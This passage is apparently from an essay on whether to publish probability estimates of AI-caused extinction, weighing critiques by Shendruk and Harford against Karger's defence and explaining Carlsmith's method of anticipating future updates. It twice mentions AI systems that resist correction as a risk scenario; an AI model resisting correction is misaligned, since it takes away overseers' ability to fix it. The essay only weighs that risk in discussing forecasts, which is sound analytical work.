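After Hubinger's post in September 2026, several writers argued that people should stop quoting such numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the probability of doom "a hunch with a percent sign". Nobody has data on extinction by AI, whereas rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of flights. Shendruk adds that combining many baseless numbers produces another baseless number, and that the exercise distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as fraud with faked videos.

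In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes how Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, made forecasts testable by requiring a precise definition and a deadline, then waiting for the outcome. This method doesn't work for a forecast that everyone will die, because no one would be left to check it. Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be much use, and gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops.

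In an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*), Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, argues for publishing numerical estimates of AI risk. He says politicians who debate the risk already assume that it is or isn't large enough to matter, but rarely say how large they think it is. Published estimates give them something to disagree with. Karger compares these estimates to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. But he says researchers don't yet know how to get good estimates of very low probabilities, and the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

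Shendruk is right that these numbers, like all credences, are not measurements. But someone who refuses to state a credence still has to decide whether a precaution is worth taking. If it is worth taking only when the risk is above 1%, someone who declines it is acting as though the risk is lower. Stating a number lets others see that assumption and challenge it.

On the tournament's short-range questions, experts and superforecasters were much more accurate than educated members of the public, so Shendruk goes too far in saying that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. But Shendruk also quotes the warning in the 2023 survey that AI researchers don't appear to be accurate forecasters across the range of questions it covered. For extinction in particular, nobody has shown that any group forecasts better than any other.

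Averaging the forecasts improved accuracy on the 38 questions. But it can't create knowledge that none of the forecasters has, as Shendruk says, or remove an error they all share.

I think Harford's mainframe story is the more useful criticism. A government can't learn from an estimate of 2% whether to worry about engineered diseases, attacks on power grids or systems that resist correction, and each calls for different precautions. So someone who hears an expert's number should ask what event it refers to, by what date, and what premises it rests on. Even careful writers lose these details. Shendruk, for example, turned Hubinger's "within the next decade" into a forecast for 2030.

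### Changing one's mind before the evidence arrives

People can check whether their estimate of extinction risk matches what they expect to believe later, even though nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use the result. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, proposed this test after noticing that each impressive new model made people more worried, including people who had expected the model to be impressive.

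To apply the test, one imagines a piece of future evidence in detail and asks what one would believe on seeing it. In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80% confident that a coming model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, they would put the chance of disaster at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

If someone says 10% today because the danger still feels remote, but expects a future model to raise their estimate to 50%, they should make most of that shift now. They shouldn't move all the way to 50%, because the model might be less capable than they expect.

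Carlsmith's 2021 forecasts about AI didn't match how he expected to react to advanced systems. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced systems by then at 65%. Together these imply that he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% if he saw such systems. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

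LEAP's experts could run the same check. Their median probability of a catastrophe by 2050 is 1% if progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid, and 2% overall. If those were the only two possibilities, 2% would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. An expert who gives these three answers but thinks rapid progress is more likely than not should raise the overall estimate above 3%.

The test assumes that a person's later judgment will be better than their present one, which is usually true because they will know more. But someone who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely to them once they are on the plane, and they have no reason to adopt that estimate at home. Carlsmith also warns against using the rule to defend an old mistake. A person who carelessly said 0.1% last year and now thinks the evidence supports 10% should say 10%, even though a consistent reasoner would have thought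 such a jump very unlikely.

The idea that one should never expect to become more worried has an exception. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, of someone travelling down a river in a boat. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is no waterfall, the traveller will see a sign after one mile. One in ten waterfalls on such rivers is big enough to kill, so the chance of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that the traveller will find no sign and raise the estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will find one and lower it to zero. The average is still 8%, so the traveller is right to wait for the sign before changing the estimate, even though they expect to become more worried.

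Someone who thinks general AI is likely to arrive and probably won't be dangerous can likewise reasonably expect their estimate of the risk to rise as general AI approaches, and to fall later if nothing goes wrong. But the rise has to be small if they were already fairly sure general AI was coming. The traveller who passes the place for the sign may go from 8% to 10%, but to reach 50% they would also need to hear something unexpected, such as the roar of a very large waterfall.

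The same test applies to other people's opinions. A reader might put the chance that a general AI will resist correction at 70%, and be about to attend a conference where they know most of the researchers put it near 10%. If the reader expects to come home at 40%, they should be at about 40% before they leave. The conference should then change their mind only if something there surprises them, such as a sceptic with a good answer to an argument they had thought unanswerable, or a roomful of sceptics who have never heard that argument.
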